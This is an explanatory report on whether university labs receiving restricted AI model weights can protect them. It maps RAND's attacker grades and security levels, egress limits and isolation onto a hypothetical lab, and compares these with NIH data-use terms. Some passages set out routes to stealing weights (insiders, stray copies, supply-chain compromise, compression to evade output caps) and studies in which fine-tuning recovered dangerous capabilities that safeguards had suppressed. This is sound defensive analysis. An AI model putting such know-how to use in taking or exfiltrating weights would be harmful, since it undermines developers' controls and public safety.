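# Can university labs keep sensitive model weights secure?

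## What a university takes on when it receives restricted weights

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model acquires in training. The computer combines a user's input with these numbers, layer by layer, to produce an output. The weights are stored as one or more ordinary files, and anyone who has those files, the matching code and enough computing power can run the model. According to NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications policy, when weights are widely available, users can customise the model in ways its developer never planned and run it on their own machines, and the developer can no longer see or control what they do.

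For most models, those are reasons to publish. But a few models might help someone design a pathogen or break into computer systems, and researchers who study these dangers often want the weights too. Several proposals therefore call for a vetted-access tier, in which only approved researchers may obtain the weights. Many of those researchers work at universities, so the arrangement depends on whether universities can keep the weights secure.

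Keeping the weights secure matters a great deal because nobody can recall a copy. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes this as having "no undo button". A developer who hosts a model can close an account or add a filter overnight, but can't do that with a downloaded file. NTIA points out that a developer can remove weights from a distribution site such as Hugging Face, but people who already have them can pass them on by other routes.

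Both works concern public release. In a vetted release, by contrast, the developer knows who received the file and has a promise about its use, so it can demand deletion and perhaps sue. But it cannot confirm that every copy is gone. If one copy reaches the open internet, as happened with Meta's LLaMA model in 2023, the release becomes public.

### Holding the file and querying a host

The usual vocabulary for degrees of access comes from the testing of commercial models. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a report for the British defence institute RUSI, define three levels:

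- **Black-box access:** the researcher sends queries and sees the outputs, with only basic documentation.
- **Grey-box access:** the researcher also gets a partial view of the internals, such as the probabilities the model gives to each possible next word, or some of its activations (the intermediate values it computes on the way to an answer). At this level the researcher may also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on data of the researcher's choosing.
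- **White-box access:** the researcher gets the weights, architecture, activations, gradients (which show how a small change to each weight would change the result) and training data, along with the developer's internal documentation.

Hurel and her co-authors took the levels from *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). That paper counts fine-tuning as white-box, so the boundary between the upper two levels is not settled. Both works concern outside evaluators of closed commercial models, but the scale applies reasonably well to university labs.

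The scale measures what a researcher can see and change, not where the file is stored. Charnock and colleagues note that developers can offer some grey-box and white-box tools without handing over the weights, through an application programming interface (API), which lets researchers send requests to a model on someone else's computers. A lab that downloads the weights gets most of the white-box powers but also takes custody of the file, and that custody creates the security problem.

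### Research that needs the weights

One line of research examines a model's internals, because a model that refuses to discuss a toxin may still contain knowledge about it. A researcher with access to activations is more likely to find that knowledge than one who can only ask the model questions.

Fine-tuning experiments test whether a model can gain dangerous abilities that its developer tried to leave out. The developers of Evo 2, a model that reads and generates DNA sequences, excluded viruses known to infect humans from its training data. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) describes a later study in which researchers fine-tuned Evo 2 on data from 110 such viruses. The fine-tuned model had a modest ability to identify variants of the Covid-19 virus that evade immunity, which shows that filtering the training data was not enough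 on its own to keep this ability out.

Testing safeguards is the strongest reason for a university to hold the weights, because the simulated attacker has them too. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) studied whether filtering a language model's training data could protect it against tampering. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), filtering out text about biological hazards made a model over ten times more resistant to relearning the material than safeguards added after training did. Another technique, weight locking, alters the weights so that ordinary fine-tuning works badly. Chan and colleagues report that informed attackers recovered some of the locked capabilities by rewriting the weights in a different mathematical form. A normal fine-tuning service would not let a customer try that attack.

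The Evo 2 team worked with weights that anyone can download, and O'Brien's group trained its own models. So these studies show what kind of work needs weights, but not how much of it needs weights that a developer would otherwise withhold.

### The vetted-access proposal

The most detailed access scheme is in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), written for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US non-profit. It sorts biological AI tools into four risk levels. At level 1, anyone may have the full model. At level 2, the user must be identifiable and legitimate. At level 3, the user also needs a reason for access, and at level 4, a specific project that requires the tool. If the developer offers only an API, each level above 1 carries the requirements of the level below it.

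The researcher applies for access, and the developer, or a platform acting for it, decides. For levels 3 and 4, Carter and Butchello want a licence that forbids further sharing, and they suggest a signature instead of a click on "I agree". No standard licence of this kind exists yet. If the request is approved, the weights go to the researcher's computers, unless the developer chooses a protected system that prevents downloads.

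*Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) proposes a larger role for the university. Its scheme borrows from the customer checks that banks perform. A researcher applies through their home institution, which confirms their identity and role and vouches for the project. The model's host then grants access to applicants from institutions it trusts. An institution that keeps vouching for people who misuse the tools risks losing access altogether.

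Google already restricts access to the weights of AlphaFold 3, a model that predicts the structures of biological molecules, though mainly for commercial reasons. The weights are free for non-commercial use, but applicants must complete Google's *AlphaFold 3* request form, and Google decides at its sole discretion. It aims to reply within two to three business days. Users may only use weights they received directly from Google.

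Carter and Butchello propose sensible checks on the person, the institution and the project. Level 2 requires an automated check of an email address or phone number and a check of institutional affiliation. Level 3 adds a video call or a government identity document, evidence of scientific activity such as publications, and a training module if one is available. At level 4, the developer looks at grant documents and at institutional support or oversight, and contacts a colleague who knows the project. None of these checks covers the computer that will hold the weights, who administers it, or how capable an attacker it could withstand on a scale such as the five security levels of RAND, a US research institute.

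Özcan and colleagues would grant downloads only to credentialed researchers, following the example of biomedical repositories that hold users to "appropriate security standards", but they do not specify the standards. Feldman and colleagues accept that their scheme cannot control models that people run locally, so they want the most capable biological models to stay with a host. Even an honest, credentialed scientist with an excellent publication record can keep the weights on a server that an intruder entered last year. A developer could add a review of the recipient's security to Carter and Butchello's list, probably most naturally under the level 4 item on institutional oversight.

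### Who answers for what inside the university

Receiving restricted weights involves at least four parties within a university. The principal investigator, the academic who leads the lab, proposes the project and is responsible for the lab members' conduct. The contracts office negotiates and signs agreements that bind the institution. Central IT runs the campus network, user accounts and many of the staff laptops, while the research computing centre runs the shared cluster on which the model will probably run. Titles and the division of responsibilities vary between universities.

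AlphaFold 3 gives some idea of how these parties divide the work. Boston University tells cluster users that its research computing staff cannot help with Google's form or intervene if Google refuses. Each user must request and download the weights individually. HKU's *alphafold 3* page has the same rule. Monash University's *AlphaFold 3* page offers the software and reference datasets but not the weights, so that users understand the legal limits for themselves. It recommends legal advice for projects with commercial interests.

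That is a reasonable way to license AlphaFold 3, but for a dangerous model it would leave a gap, because the person who accepts the terms relies on storage run by staff who have no part in the agreement. An agreement with the institution would at least involve the contracts office. Google's *AlphaGenome Model Terms of Use*, for a more recent biology model, refer to weights that Google makes available to organisations. Even then, someone in the contracts office has to ask the computing centre whether it can do what the university is about to promise.

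### One lab, from approval to download

A hypothetical computational biology lab has eight members: a principal investigator, two postdoctoral researchers, four doctoral students and a visiting master's student. The lab owns one workstation and does its heavy computing on a cluster it shares with hundreds of other researchers. It applies for the weights of a high-risk biology model to test the model's safeguards.

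The developer checks the investigator's identity, publications and grant, and telephones a colleague in the department. The contracts office signs the licence. A download link arrives, and the investigator forwards it to the doctoral student who will run the experiments. She downloads the file to her laptop and copies it to the cluster, the same order of steps that Monash gives its AlphaFold 3 users. The University of Pittsburgh's *Alpha Fold 3* instructions have the user put the weights file in a folder called "models", and she does likewise. Within a few weeks the file could be in all of these places:

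| Where a copy rests | How it gets there | Who runs the place |
|---|---|---|
| Student's laptop | The first download | The student, perhaps with central IT |
| Cloud backup of the laptop | Automatic synchronisation | An outside company |
| Lab's project folder on the cluster | Transfer from the laptop | Research computing centre; the lab chooses who can read it |
| Backup of the project folder | Scheduled copying | Research computing centre |
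| Scratch space (fast temporary storage) | The student copies it there to speed up her jobs | Research computing centre |
| Memory and local disks of the computing nodes | Each job loads the weights | Research computing centre |
| Fine-tuned versions | Training runs save them at intervals | The lab, on the centre's storage |
| Lab workstation | A postdoctoral researcher makes a smaller version for quick tests | The lab alone |

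The developer's records may show one recipient and one download. If the developer applied the AlphaFold 3 rule, under which every user obtains a separate copy, the records would be more complete, but the cluster could hold eight project copies instead of one. When the licence ends, the investigator can quickly delete the project folder, but the backups will remain until they expire on the centre's schedule, and the workstation copy will remain until somebody remembers to delete it.

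A careful lab could do better than this, for example by downloading the weights straight to the cluster instead of through a laptop. Some centres also do not back up large project folders. But the developer could not have learned from the vetting which kind of lab it was dealing with.

### Small biology models and trillion-parameter models

Copies spread more easily when the file is small. At two bytes per parameter, a common format, a specialised model with one billion parameters takes up 2 gigabytes. It fits on a memory stick, crosses a one-gigabit network connection in 16 seconds and runs on a single workstation. A general model with a trillion parameters takes up 2 terabytes. Transferring it over the same connection takes about four and a half hours, and just holding the weights in memory takes 25 graphics processors with 80 gigabytes each. By storing each parameter in half a byte, a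 thief can cut the file to 500 gigabytes and the number of processors to seven. Most people don't have that many at home, but a company or a government could easily get them.

However, a model's size is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. Carter and Butchello's example of a level 4 tool is a model trained on the genomes of high-risk pathogens and validated with new experimental data. Such a model need not be large. Their example of a level 2 tool is a broad biological model trained on huge amounts of varied sequence data but not validated experimentally. Small weight files, which are the easiest to lose, may therefore include some that most need protection.

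Universities also build such models. RFdiffusion, a widely used protein-design model, came out of a laboratory at the University of Washington. When a university trains a model, the weights and the intermediate versions saved during training sit on its cluster before any outsider has judged the risk. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) proposes that labs train on the most hazardous data only inside controlled research environments that bar the export of raw weights.

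Chan and colleagues cite a survey that counted 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries and assessed 57 of the most advanced in detail. Of the tools it classed as potentially dangerous, 61.5% were fully open source. An academic lab that restricted its model would have to vet applicants for access itself, year after year. Carter and Butchello expect this to be hard for developers at institutions with few resources or high staff turnover.

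## How much protection dangerous weights would need

The protection that a set of weights needs depends mainly on who might try to steal it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) is the most detailed public attempt to match defences to attackers. It grades attackers by their resources, lists the routes they could take to the weights, and works out what it would take to block them. RAND interviewed 32 people for the report, including security staff at leading AI companies, government security specialists and two experts on insider threats.

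RAND wrote the report for AI companies, and its breakdown of interviewees has no category for university staff. RAND also assumed large models, whose weights run to terabytes. The results may therefore not fully apply to a university lab, especially one with a small biology model.

### Five grades of attacker

RAND grades operations rather than organisations. An intelligence agency may spend heavily on one target and very little on another, so its operations can fall into more than one grade. Each grade of operational capacity (OC) has a matching security level (SL).

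| Grade | Typical attackers | People and time | Budget up to | Head start | Matching level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days | $1,000 | None | SL1 |
| OC2 | Professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks | $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure | SL2 |
| OC3 | Crime syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies, insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure or, for insiders, legitimate access | SL3 |
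| OC4 | Leading state-sponsored groups on standard operations | 100 people, one year | $10 million | State resources, such as intercepted communications | SL4 |
| OC5 | The most capable states on their top priorities | 1,000 people, several years | $1 billion | Access built up over decades | SL5 |

OC3 is the most important grade for a university. It covers both a criminal group with a million dollars and a single disgruntled employee, who has far less money and skill but already has a password. RAND groups them because robust defence against either takes a similar investment, although the measures only partly overlap. A doctoral student with a grievance and access to the project folder would be an OC3 attacker.

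RAND estimates that the top cyber-capable nations can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, enough that a university lab could be a target if it holds something a government wants. Only a handful of operations reach OC5.

None of the levels guarantees security. RAND says a system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely" stop all or most of the attackers that level is designed for. For SL5, it says only that someone could plausibly make that claim.

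### Thirty-eight routes to the weights

RAND lists 38 attack vectors in nine categories. Four are ordinary computer intrusion: running unauthorised code, stealing passwords and other credentials, breaking the access control system, and bypassing it. The other five cover weaknesses particular to AI software; eavesdropping and entry to isolated networks; physical break-ins; attacks through suppliers; and human intelligence, which includes bribery, extortion and planting a candidate in a job.

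Many attack routes are cheap. A $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of the computer it plugs into. The intruders who breached LastPass, a company that stores people's passwords, started by exploiting a flaw in a media program on an employee's personal computer, though a fix had been available for more than two years. RAND also cites the December 2022 compromise of a software package that PyTorch depends on. PyTorch is among the most common tools for building AI models in both universities and companies.

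One route on the list is to steal a less secure copy of the file, which a thief can do however well the main copy is protected. The hypothetical lab in the previous section soon had several such copies.

To decide which defences belong at which level, RAND asked its experts to score each vector from 1 to 5 for each grade of attacker. The score represents how likely a single operation would be to succeed against an average technology company with SL1 protection. A defence against a vector then goes into the lowest level whose attackers score above 1 for that vector. Eight of the 38 vectors are realistic only for OC4 and OC5, so less capable attackers could realistically use up to 30.

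These scores are rounded expert opinion, not measured success rates. The experts mostly agreed about less capable attackers and ordinary digital intrusion, but disagreed much more about state attackers and about attacks through physical entry, suppliers or human intelligence. The scores date from 2024, and RAND warned that the feasibility of some attacks could change substantially over time.

### What the levels require

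For each level, RAND describes a benchmark of the measures a system would need, at a minimum, to meet that level's goal. The levels are cumulative, so an SL3 system also has everything in SL1 and SL2. The table below lists the measures most relevant to a university.

| | SL1 | SL2 | SL3 | SL4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storage of weights | Mainly with standard cloud providers, with encryption | Only on servers, never on laptops; searches for stray copies or a block on making them | A few centrally managed locations; researchers cannot make another copy | Physically separate systems with a small number of defined connections |
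| People with access | Relevant groups of employees | Relevant employees, including the whole development team | 100 with capped output, 50 with direct access on an isolated network, 20 able to make copies | As SL3, with no access for third parties |
| Egress limits | None | None | One of three options: for example, less than 1% of the size of the weights per year | Hardware limits on all connections together: for example, 5% per year |
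| Hardware | Modern devices with built-in protection against malicious code | Hardware security keys; every device on the network visible | Machines that hold weights do nothing less secure | Audited hardware; chips that protect weights during use, when available |
| Physical security | Cloud provider's guards | Guarded data centre; log of visitors | Two locked doors or staffed checkpoints; frequent sweeps for intruders and devices | Guards and digital systems on every route; no phones or laptops nearby |
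| Insider programme | Basic training | Regular training and mock phishing | Background checks; extensive screening every six months for people with access | Monitoring on the model of the US programme for nuclear weapons staff |
| Outside testing | None; internal review each year | Review and attempted break-in by an accredited outside firm | Elite outside team with access to code and employee credentials | Outside team with experience of foreign intelligence services |

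The hypothetical lab would fail SL2 on its first day, when the student downloaded the weights to her laptop. The lab could fix this fairly easily by downloading the weights directly to a server and regularly searching for stray copies. A larger problem is that SL2's threat model leaves out insiders, whom RAND considers one of the biggest risks for a system at that level.

At SL3, even authorised users cannot read the weights directly, since anyone who can read a file can copy it. RAND suggests three ways to let them work with the model anyway. First, the security team can offer a small set of functions for running or fine-tuning the model, after checking that they are hard to abuse. Checking is tricky because even a function that returns one weight by its position will reveal every weight if someone runs it often enough. Second, researchers can run any code they like on a server that caps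 how much data leaves. Third, they can work freely on a computer with no network connection and no usable ports, in a room where nobody brings storage devices in or out.

Popular software for interpretability research, which studies how a model works inside, meets none of these conditions in normal use because it gives the researcher full access to the weights. The same software could run in the isolated room, so SL3 would not stop this research, but researchers would have to work there instead of at their desks. RAND expects the isolated room to cost more than the other options and to be harder to scale.

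Some SL3 figures make little sense for a university. A lab of eight is far below the limits on the number of people with access, though administrators who can read the lab's folder also count. The SL3 security team should have at least 24 members or 5% of the organisation's headcount, whichever is larger. That means 24 people if the organisation is the lab, or 500 if it is a university with 10,000 employees. RAND presumably had neither case in mind, and a licence that only said "SL3" would leave the two sides to argue about the team's size.

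SL3 also includes the measures in NIST SP 800-171, the US standard for protecting sensitive government information held outside government. A university that meets that standard has completed one item on the SL3 list.

SL4 requires a security team of about 100 people with a veto over decisions that would weaken security. It also requires four independent layers of defence around the weights, compared with two at SL3, and each layer should hold if all the others fail. A clear policy must bar third parties from ever having access to the weights. Read literally, this would stop a developer protecting a model at SL4 from sending the weights to a university, however well the university protects them.

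The experts broadly agreed on SL1 and SL2, and differed mostly on details at SL3. They disagreed more fundamentally about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder an OC5 operation. SL3 is therefore the highest level for which RAND's list has fairly solid expert support.

### The first draft of an SL5 standard

In 2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet achieve SL5. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) have since published a first draft of how to do it, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They belong to the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that wants leading AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to. The draft covers only the measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and hardware.

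In this design, the company's most sensitive work happens on a network with no outside connections. The weights sit there in "weight enclaves", each confined to a single facility, with a physical limit on how fast data can leave. The rooms have no windows unless safety codes require them. Only people with the highest of five grades of vetting may enter without an escort, and two of them must be present at all times.

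Of the draft's rules, the ban on interactive coding inside the enclaves would change academic research most. A researcher studying a model's internals often runs a few lines of code, looks at the result and then decides what to try next. Under the draft, all code must pass testing and carry a cryptographic signature before it can run in an enclave, so an experiment that now takes an afternoon could take weeks.

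Thiergart and colleagues say they do not know whether a private organisation can vet people well enough without government help, or whether encryption can adequately protect long-distance links between sites from the most capable states. Current commercial AI chips are also not secure enough, partly because their makers do not design the security features to withstand physical attack. If AI companies with large security budgets need until 2028 or later to reach this level of protection, a university lab will not reach it by itself.

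The draft is mainly meant for a company close to automating its own AI research. That company's model weights would be an obvious target for foreign governments, and a developer that thought it needed SL5 would have no good reason to put a copy on a university campus.

### Secrets that travel with the weights

A recipient may also learn how the developer built the model, because the weights can reveal some of the techniques even without the internal documentation. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), another RAND report, extends the five-level scheme to this kind of knowledge. It lists 44 attack vectors, most of them from the earlier list, but six are specific to ideas, such as getting someone to reveal information in conversation or reading a screen over their shoulder.

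Academics would find the measures at security levels 3 and 4 harder to accept than a locked server room, and few would agree to all of them in exchange for access to a model. At level 3, staff sign a separate confidentiality agreement for each compartment of sensitive work and cannot use their own devices for research. At level 4, the organisation reviews publications, sets social media policies, restricts international travel and requires staff to report certain relationships.

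Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that a company can reasonably choose different levels of protection for its weights and its methods. A biology model whose design is already in a journal may have little left to hide about its methods. The developer of a commercial model could withhold any documentation the experiment does not need, which would be much simpler than asking a university to control what its staff talk about.

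### Requirements need someone to check them

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, RAND, 2025) examined seven US security regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. It found that an effective regime needs a capable body in charge, clear requirements, a way to verify compliance and a way to enforce it. Where one of these was weak, compliance was less widespread and security gaps were more frequent.

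Mitch and colleagues compare four approaches to security at AI developers. A law could impose standards, which the government would check through inspections and attempted break-ins. The federal government could buy only from developers it has authorised. Industry could run a certification scheme, or companies could regulate themselves with some government help. They rate the legal standards highest for security and likely compliance, but expect them to burden the industry most.

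They did not consider universities that receive weights, but a vetted-access licence works like a small compliance regime, so the same four elements apply. The access schemes in the previous section have a decision-maker, usually the developer, and some can enforce their terms by withdrawing access. However, they set no requirements for the recipient's computers, so there is nothing to verify. Adding "SL3" to the licence would supply a requirement. Someone would still have to check compliance by visiting, or at least by reading an outside tester's report.

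### What AI companies promise for their own weights

A developer would find it hard to demand that a university protect model weights better than the developer protects the same weights itself. Several companies have public policies that tie protection to a model's capabilities. RAND cites two from 2023, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. It observes that such policies often define their levels by the attackers the company intends to resist, but that in 2024 they did not yet contain concrete plans for security measures.

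The security level that a policy like this promises determines which attackers it leaves out. A company that promises protection equivalent to SL3 does not promise to stop the standard operations of leading states, and one that promises only SL2 does not promise to stop its own employees either. SL5 remains a goal even for the largest companies, although security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the draft standard.

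Companies' progress on the lower levels is harder to establish. Many of the experts RAND interviewed understood that organisations had already adopted many of the measures at those levels, but this is informed opinion rather than the result of an audit. Mitch and colleagues doubt that self-regulation is enough, given competitive pressure and inconsistent approaches.

A university negotiating for weights should ask the developer which attackers it plans for and which it leaves out, and get the answer in writing. It makes little sense to require a computational biology lab to stop a foreign intelligence service if the developer's own defences would not. If the developer wants to see the university's results, the university can fairly ask to see what the developer's outside testers found.

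Protecting the weights as well as the developer does may not be enough, because each university that receives them gives thieves another place to try. Suppose that each of 20 universities has a 2% chance of losing the weights in a given year. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one university loses them is about 33%. These numbers are invented, but the overall risk grows with each added lab, so a developer that plans to approve many labs needs either stronger protection at each one or a shorter list.

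### How to choose a level

RAND's levels describe what it would take to stop a given attacker. RAND does not say which models need which level, so the developer has to decide which attacker to plan for. The developer can consider the harm the model enables, who would want it, and how soon anyone will be able to download an equivalent.

The relevant harm is what a thief could do with the weights that they could not already do. This added harm is large if the model lets a small group do what previously took a national laboratory, but small if it only saves an expert an afternoon of library research. If the added harm is small, the developer should consider publishing the weights, which would avoid the administrative work of protecting them.

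To decide how much protection a model needs, the developer should consider the most capable operation that somebody would plausibly mount to steal it. A state could steal almost anything from a university, but it has other priorities. Cost gives some guidance, since a group is unlikely to spend $1 million stealing a model that it could train for $100,000. This reasoning works better for criminals than for governments because, as RAND points out, states with existing hacking infrastructure can mount an extra attack for much less than its apparent cost.

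Weights no longer need protection once anyone can download an equivalent model. If the developer expects an equivalent in six months, protection is useful for six months at most, and an elaborate facility might not be ready by then. Such forecasts are unreliable, so the licence should set a date for reviewing the level of protection.

The developer can start with the security level that matches the most capable plausible attacker. It can go lower if the harm is limited or an open equivalent is close, and higher if it plans to approve many recipients. If the lab can't meet the resulting level, it should not get the weights, though it may still be able to use the model on somebody else's computers.

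### A biological design model

Suppose the hypothetical lab wants a one-billion-parameter model trained on the genomes of high-risk pathogens, which would fit Carter and Butchello's example of a level 4 tool. The worst outcome is that the model helps someone make a more dangerous pathogen. Plausible thieves include well-resourced terrorist groups and insiders, both of which RAND places in OC3, so the starting point is SL3.

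Most of the potentially dangerous biological tools in the survey that Chan and colleagues cite were already fully open source, so an open equivalent may soon be available. The developer would need to show that its model adds something important to these tools. If it does, the case for SL3 holds until another group publishes an equivalent model.

Egress limits do little to protect a model this small. The file is 2 gigabytes, or 500 megabytes if a thief compresses it to half a byte per parameter. RAND suggests, as an example, that each approved researcher could take out 1 gigabyte a month, which is enough for two compressed copies. The SL5 cap of 50 gigabytes a month, which suits much larger models, would allow 100. A limit of 1% of the compressed file per year would be safe, but the whole lab could then export only 5 megabytes of results a year. RAND acknowledges that limiting output may stop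 being workable if much smaller models become dangerous.

The isolated room suits the small model much better, because the model runs on a single workstation. The lab could put that machine in a locked room, remove its network hardware, disable its ports and keep phones and memory sticks out. The room would be unpleasant to work in, and somebody would have to enforce the ban on devices, since a memory stick the size of a fingernail could hold the entire model. But a university department could manage this, whereas it could not staff a security team the size of a company's.

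A government with its own weapons scientists might be able to train a similar model, or might prefer to steal this one. If the developer expects an OC4 attack, the locked workstation is inadequate and the weights should stay where they are.

### A frontier general model

Now suppose the lab wants the weights of a leading general model with a trillion parameters, to test whether its safeguards survive fine-tuning. Almost every kind of attacker would want these weights. Criminals could remove the safeguards, competitors could avoid the cost of training, and Thiergart and colleagues argue that states have strong incentives to acquire models that can automate AI research. The starting point for security is at least SL4, and SL5 if the model can automate AI research. By RAND's standards, the developer should not give the lab the weights.

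A model needs less protection as it ages, because stealing it gives nobody much of an advantage once similar models are freely available. Before then, there may be a period when SL3 is reasonable and the model is still interesting to study.

During that period, egress limits would help a great deal. The compressed file is 500 gigabytes, so a researcher with an allowance of 1 gigabyte a month would need almost 42 years to take it out. RAND recommends a large safety margin, because part of a model may be useful and thieves may find better ways to compress it. Even if the developer assumes that a thief would need to take out only 200 gigabytes, a tenth of the model's original 2 terabytes, the theft would still take nearly 17 years at that rate.

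An intruder who controlled 50 such accounts, the maximum in RAND's example, could do it in four months. The 50 allowances would total 600 gigabytes a year, far more than 1% of the model. A licence should therefore cap the combined total for all accounts rather than rely on individual allowances.

The large model is hard to isolate because its uncompressed weights need 25 graphics processors, which would take up four eight-processor servers. Under SL3, those servers could not also run less secure work for other people. Few labs have four such servers to themselves, and a research computing centre that set them aside would have to make its other users wait. Isolation is therefore practical for the biology model but not for the general model, while egress limits are useful for the general model but nearly useless for the biology model, so one standard set of security terms for both would be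 a mistake.

### Is SL3 a reasonable minimum?

Some people would say that any weights worth restricting need at least SL3. RAND does not claim this, but some of the experts it interviewed were similarly strict about access, insisting that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls drastically, for example to the low tens. The experts also generally agreed that insiders are a significant risk, and SL2 does not cover insiders. The argument for SL3 is strong in a university, because every member of the lab is an insider once their account opens.

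Others object to the burden of such protection. Some of RAND's interviewees thought that such a drastic cut in access was unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified, and some thought that output limits would be ineffective and would severely harm legitimate work. Mitch and colleagues warn that overly strict security requirements could limit innovation and hinder small firms. They were writing about companies, but the concern applies at least as much to a lab of eight people on a three-year grant. If only the richest institutions can meet the requirements, developers will face less outside scrutiny, including tests of whether their safeguards work. And if an equivalent model with open weights appears soon afterwards, the public will have gained very little from excluding those outsiders.

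The two sides may disagree less about a particular lab than they do in general. A small group could adopt several SL3 measures at little expense, including limiting access to a few people, keeping copies off laptops, and storing the weights on a separate machine. Most labs could never afford the security team and the elite outside testers, but a university or a funder might provide those once for many labs. A developer should still be careful about dropping measures. RAND stresses that extra effort against one kind of attack does not make up for a gap elsewhere, and its experts could not agree on which measures matter most.

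SL3 seems the right default for weights that could help cause serious and irreversible harm. A developer that settles for SL2 accepts that a single dishonest student could take the weights. That risk might be tolerable if an equivalent model will be public within months, but then the developer should also ask why it is restricting its own.

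## What data use agreements require of a university

Universities already sign data use agreements, in which they promise to protect restricted data they receive from others, such as patients' DNA sequences, and to limit how they use it. A developer that wants to send model weights to a university would probably start from such an agreement, because contracts offices know how to handle one.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, supports controlled-access data repositories, which hold information about study participants and release it only to approved researchers. NIH's *Controlled-Access Data Repository Guidebook* (2025) sets out detailed standard terms for these repositories' data use agreements.

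### A standard agreement, clause by clause

Under the clause on users, only permanent employees at the level of a professor or senior researcher can apply for the data, although doctoral students, postdoctoral researchers and technicians may work with it under the applicant's supervision. An official who can legally bind the university confirms the applicant's position, and the repository must reject applications from private email addresses such as Gmail. NIH then relies on the applicant to supervise the other users. According to the University of Kentucky's *Extracted Questions and Answers from NIH Security Best Practices* (2025), which is drawn from two NIH webinars, NIH records the principal investigator's name, institution and planned research but does not track individual users.

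The applicant also states the research's purpose, objectives, study design and analysis plan. An NIH committee reviews this statement before it approves access. Approval lasts for 12 months at most, and each renewal requires a report on progress, publications and any violations of the terms. After researchers download the data, NIH depends largely on what they report about themselves.

The data must stay on systems that meet NIST SP 800-171, and many universities direct researchers to a few approved ones. USC's *NIH Security Best Practices for Users of NIH Controlled Access Data Repositories* (2026) lists one system at the university and two outside it, and warns that setting one up may cost money and take several weeks. WashU's *NIST SP 800-171 Compliance for Controlled-Access Data Security* rules out the university's general accounts with Box, Amazon, Microsoft and Google because they do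 not meet the standard. WashU reviews its approved facilities every year and has an outside party review them every three years, although NIH asks only for a signed statement.

The same standard covers encryption, which NIH expects to comply with FIPS 140-3, the US government's rules for cryptographic products. Encryption protects the data if someone steals a disk, but it does not stop a logged-in user who has permission to read the file. Usually only the university's own staff check the settings.

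Under the clause on onward sharing, the university may not pass the data to anyone outside the approved request. Collaborators elsewhere need approval through their own institution, after which the two groups may exchange data securely. An investigator who changes jobs must close the project and apply again from the new university. If they leave without doing so, the old university must tell NIH immediately, so NIH again depends on the university to notice.

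The university must notify NIH within 24 hours of identifying a security incident and send a detailed written report within three business days. It must later document that it has fixed the problem, and NIH may investigate. These deadlines are short, but they start only when somebody identifies the incident, so a theft that nobody notices will go unreported.

At the end of the project, the university must destroy all copies and versions of the data, on its own hardware and on any outside service, unless a law or government policy requires it to keep some. The investigator and the signing official give their assurance that this has happened, but the guidebook does not require them to prove it.

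NIH can respond to a violation by immediately suspending the investigator's or the whole institution's access to all NIH controlled-access data, and it can also go to court. Suspension is a serious threat to a large medical school, where one careless lab could halt the work of dozens of others. The threat would be weaker from an AI developer that had supplied one model to one lab, because no other lab would lose access.

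### What NIST SP 800-171 contains

NIST, the US standards agency, wrote SP 800-171 for controlled unclassified information (CUI), which is unclassified government information that law or policy requires people to protect. According to *NIST SP 800-171*, a July 2025 guide from the Coalition for Academic Scientific Computation, the standard until recently mainly affected universities with Defense Department or NASA contracts. NIH does not consider its genomic data to be CUI but adopted the standard as good practice, and an AI developer could do the same.

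The standard groups its requirements into families. These are some of the requirements in revision 2 and what they would mean for a file of weights:

| Family | Example of a requirement | Effect on weights |
|---|---|---|
| Access control | Limit access to authorised users and to the functions they need | Other users of the cluster cannot open the file |
| Identification and authentication | Use more than a password for network logins | A stolen password is not enough |
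| Audit and accountability | Keep logs that trace actions to individual users | Staff may be able to work out who copied the file |
| Media protection | Control the use of removable media | Copying a small model to a memory stick becomes harder |
| Personnel security | Screen people before access; protect the system when they leave | Someone must tell the computing centre that a student has left |
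| System and communications protection | Block network traffic unless a rule allows it | An intruder has fewer ways to send the file out |

Revision 2 has 110 requirements in 14 families. Revision 3, published in May 2024, has 97 requirements in 17 families. Many requirements have several parts, and by CASC's count the number of separate points to assess rises from 320 in revision 2 to 390 in revision 3. NIH accepts either revision but wants universities that use the older one to plan for the newer.

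A university first draws a boundary around every component that stores, processes or transmits the protected data, including any workstation that handles it. The boundary need not include the whole campus, and most institutions build a separate environment to keep it small. The university then writes a system security plan describing how it meets each requirement. For each requirement it does not yet meet, it writes a plan of action and milestones, stating what it will do and by when.

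Many requirements leave the details to the university. For example, NIH told webinar participants that systems must be scanned for security weaknesses, but that each organisation decides on the type and frequency of scans. One university can scan every night and another every three months, and both meet the standard. This difference would appear in their security plans but not in the statement that NIH receives.

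### The attacker behind the standard

NIST derived SP 800-171 from the US government's moderate baseline, a set of controls for information whose loss would cause serious harm. The standard does not specify which attackers a compliant system should be able to stop. The government has a separate high category for information whose loss could be severe or catastrophic. A model that a developer restricts because it could help someone cause a pandemic fits that category, so SP 800-171 would be a rather low standard for it.

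RAND's scale supports this, since SP 800-171 is only one item on its SL3 list. A university could meet all 110 SP 800-171 requirements and still let an authorised researcher read the weights directly, which SL3 does not allow.

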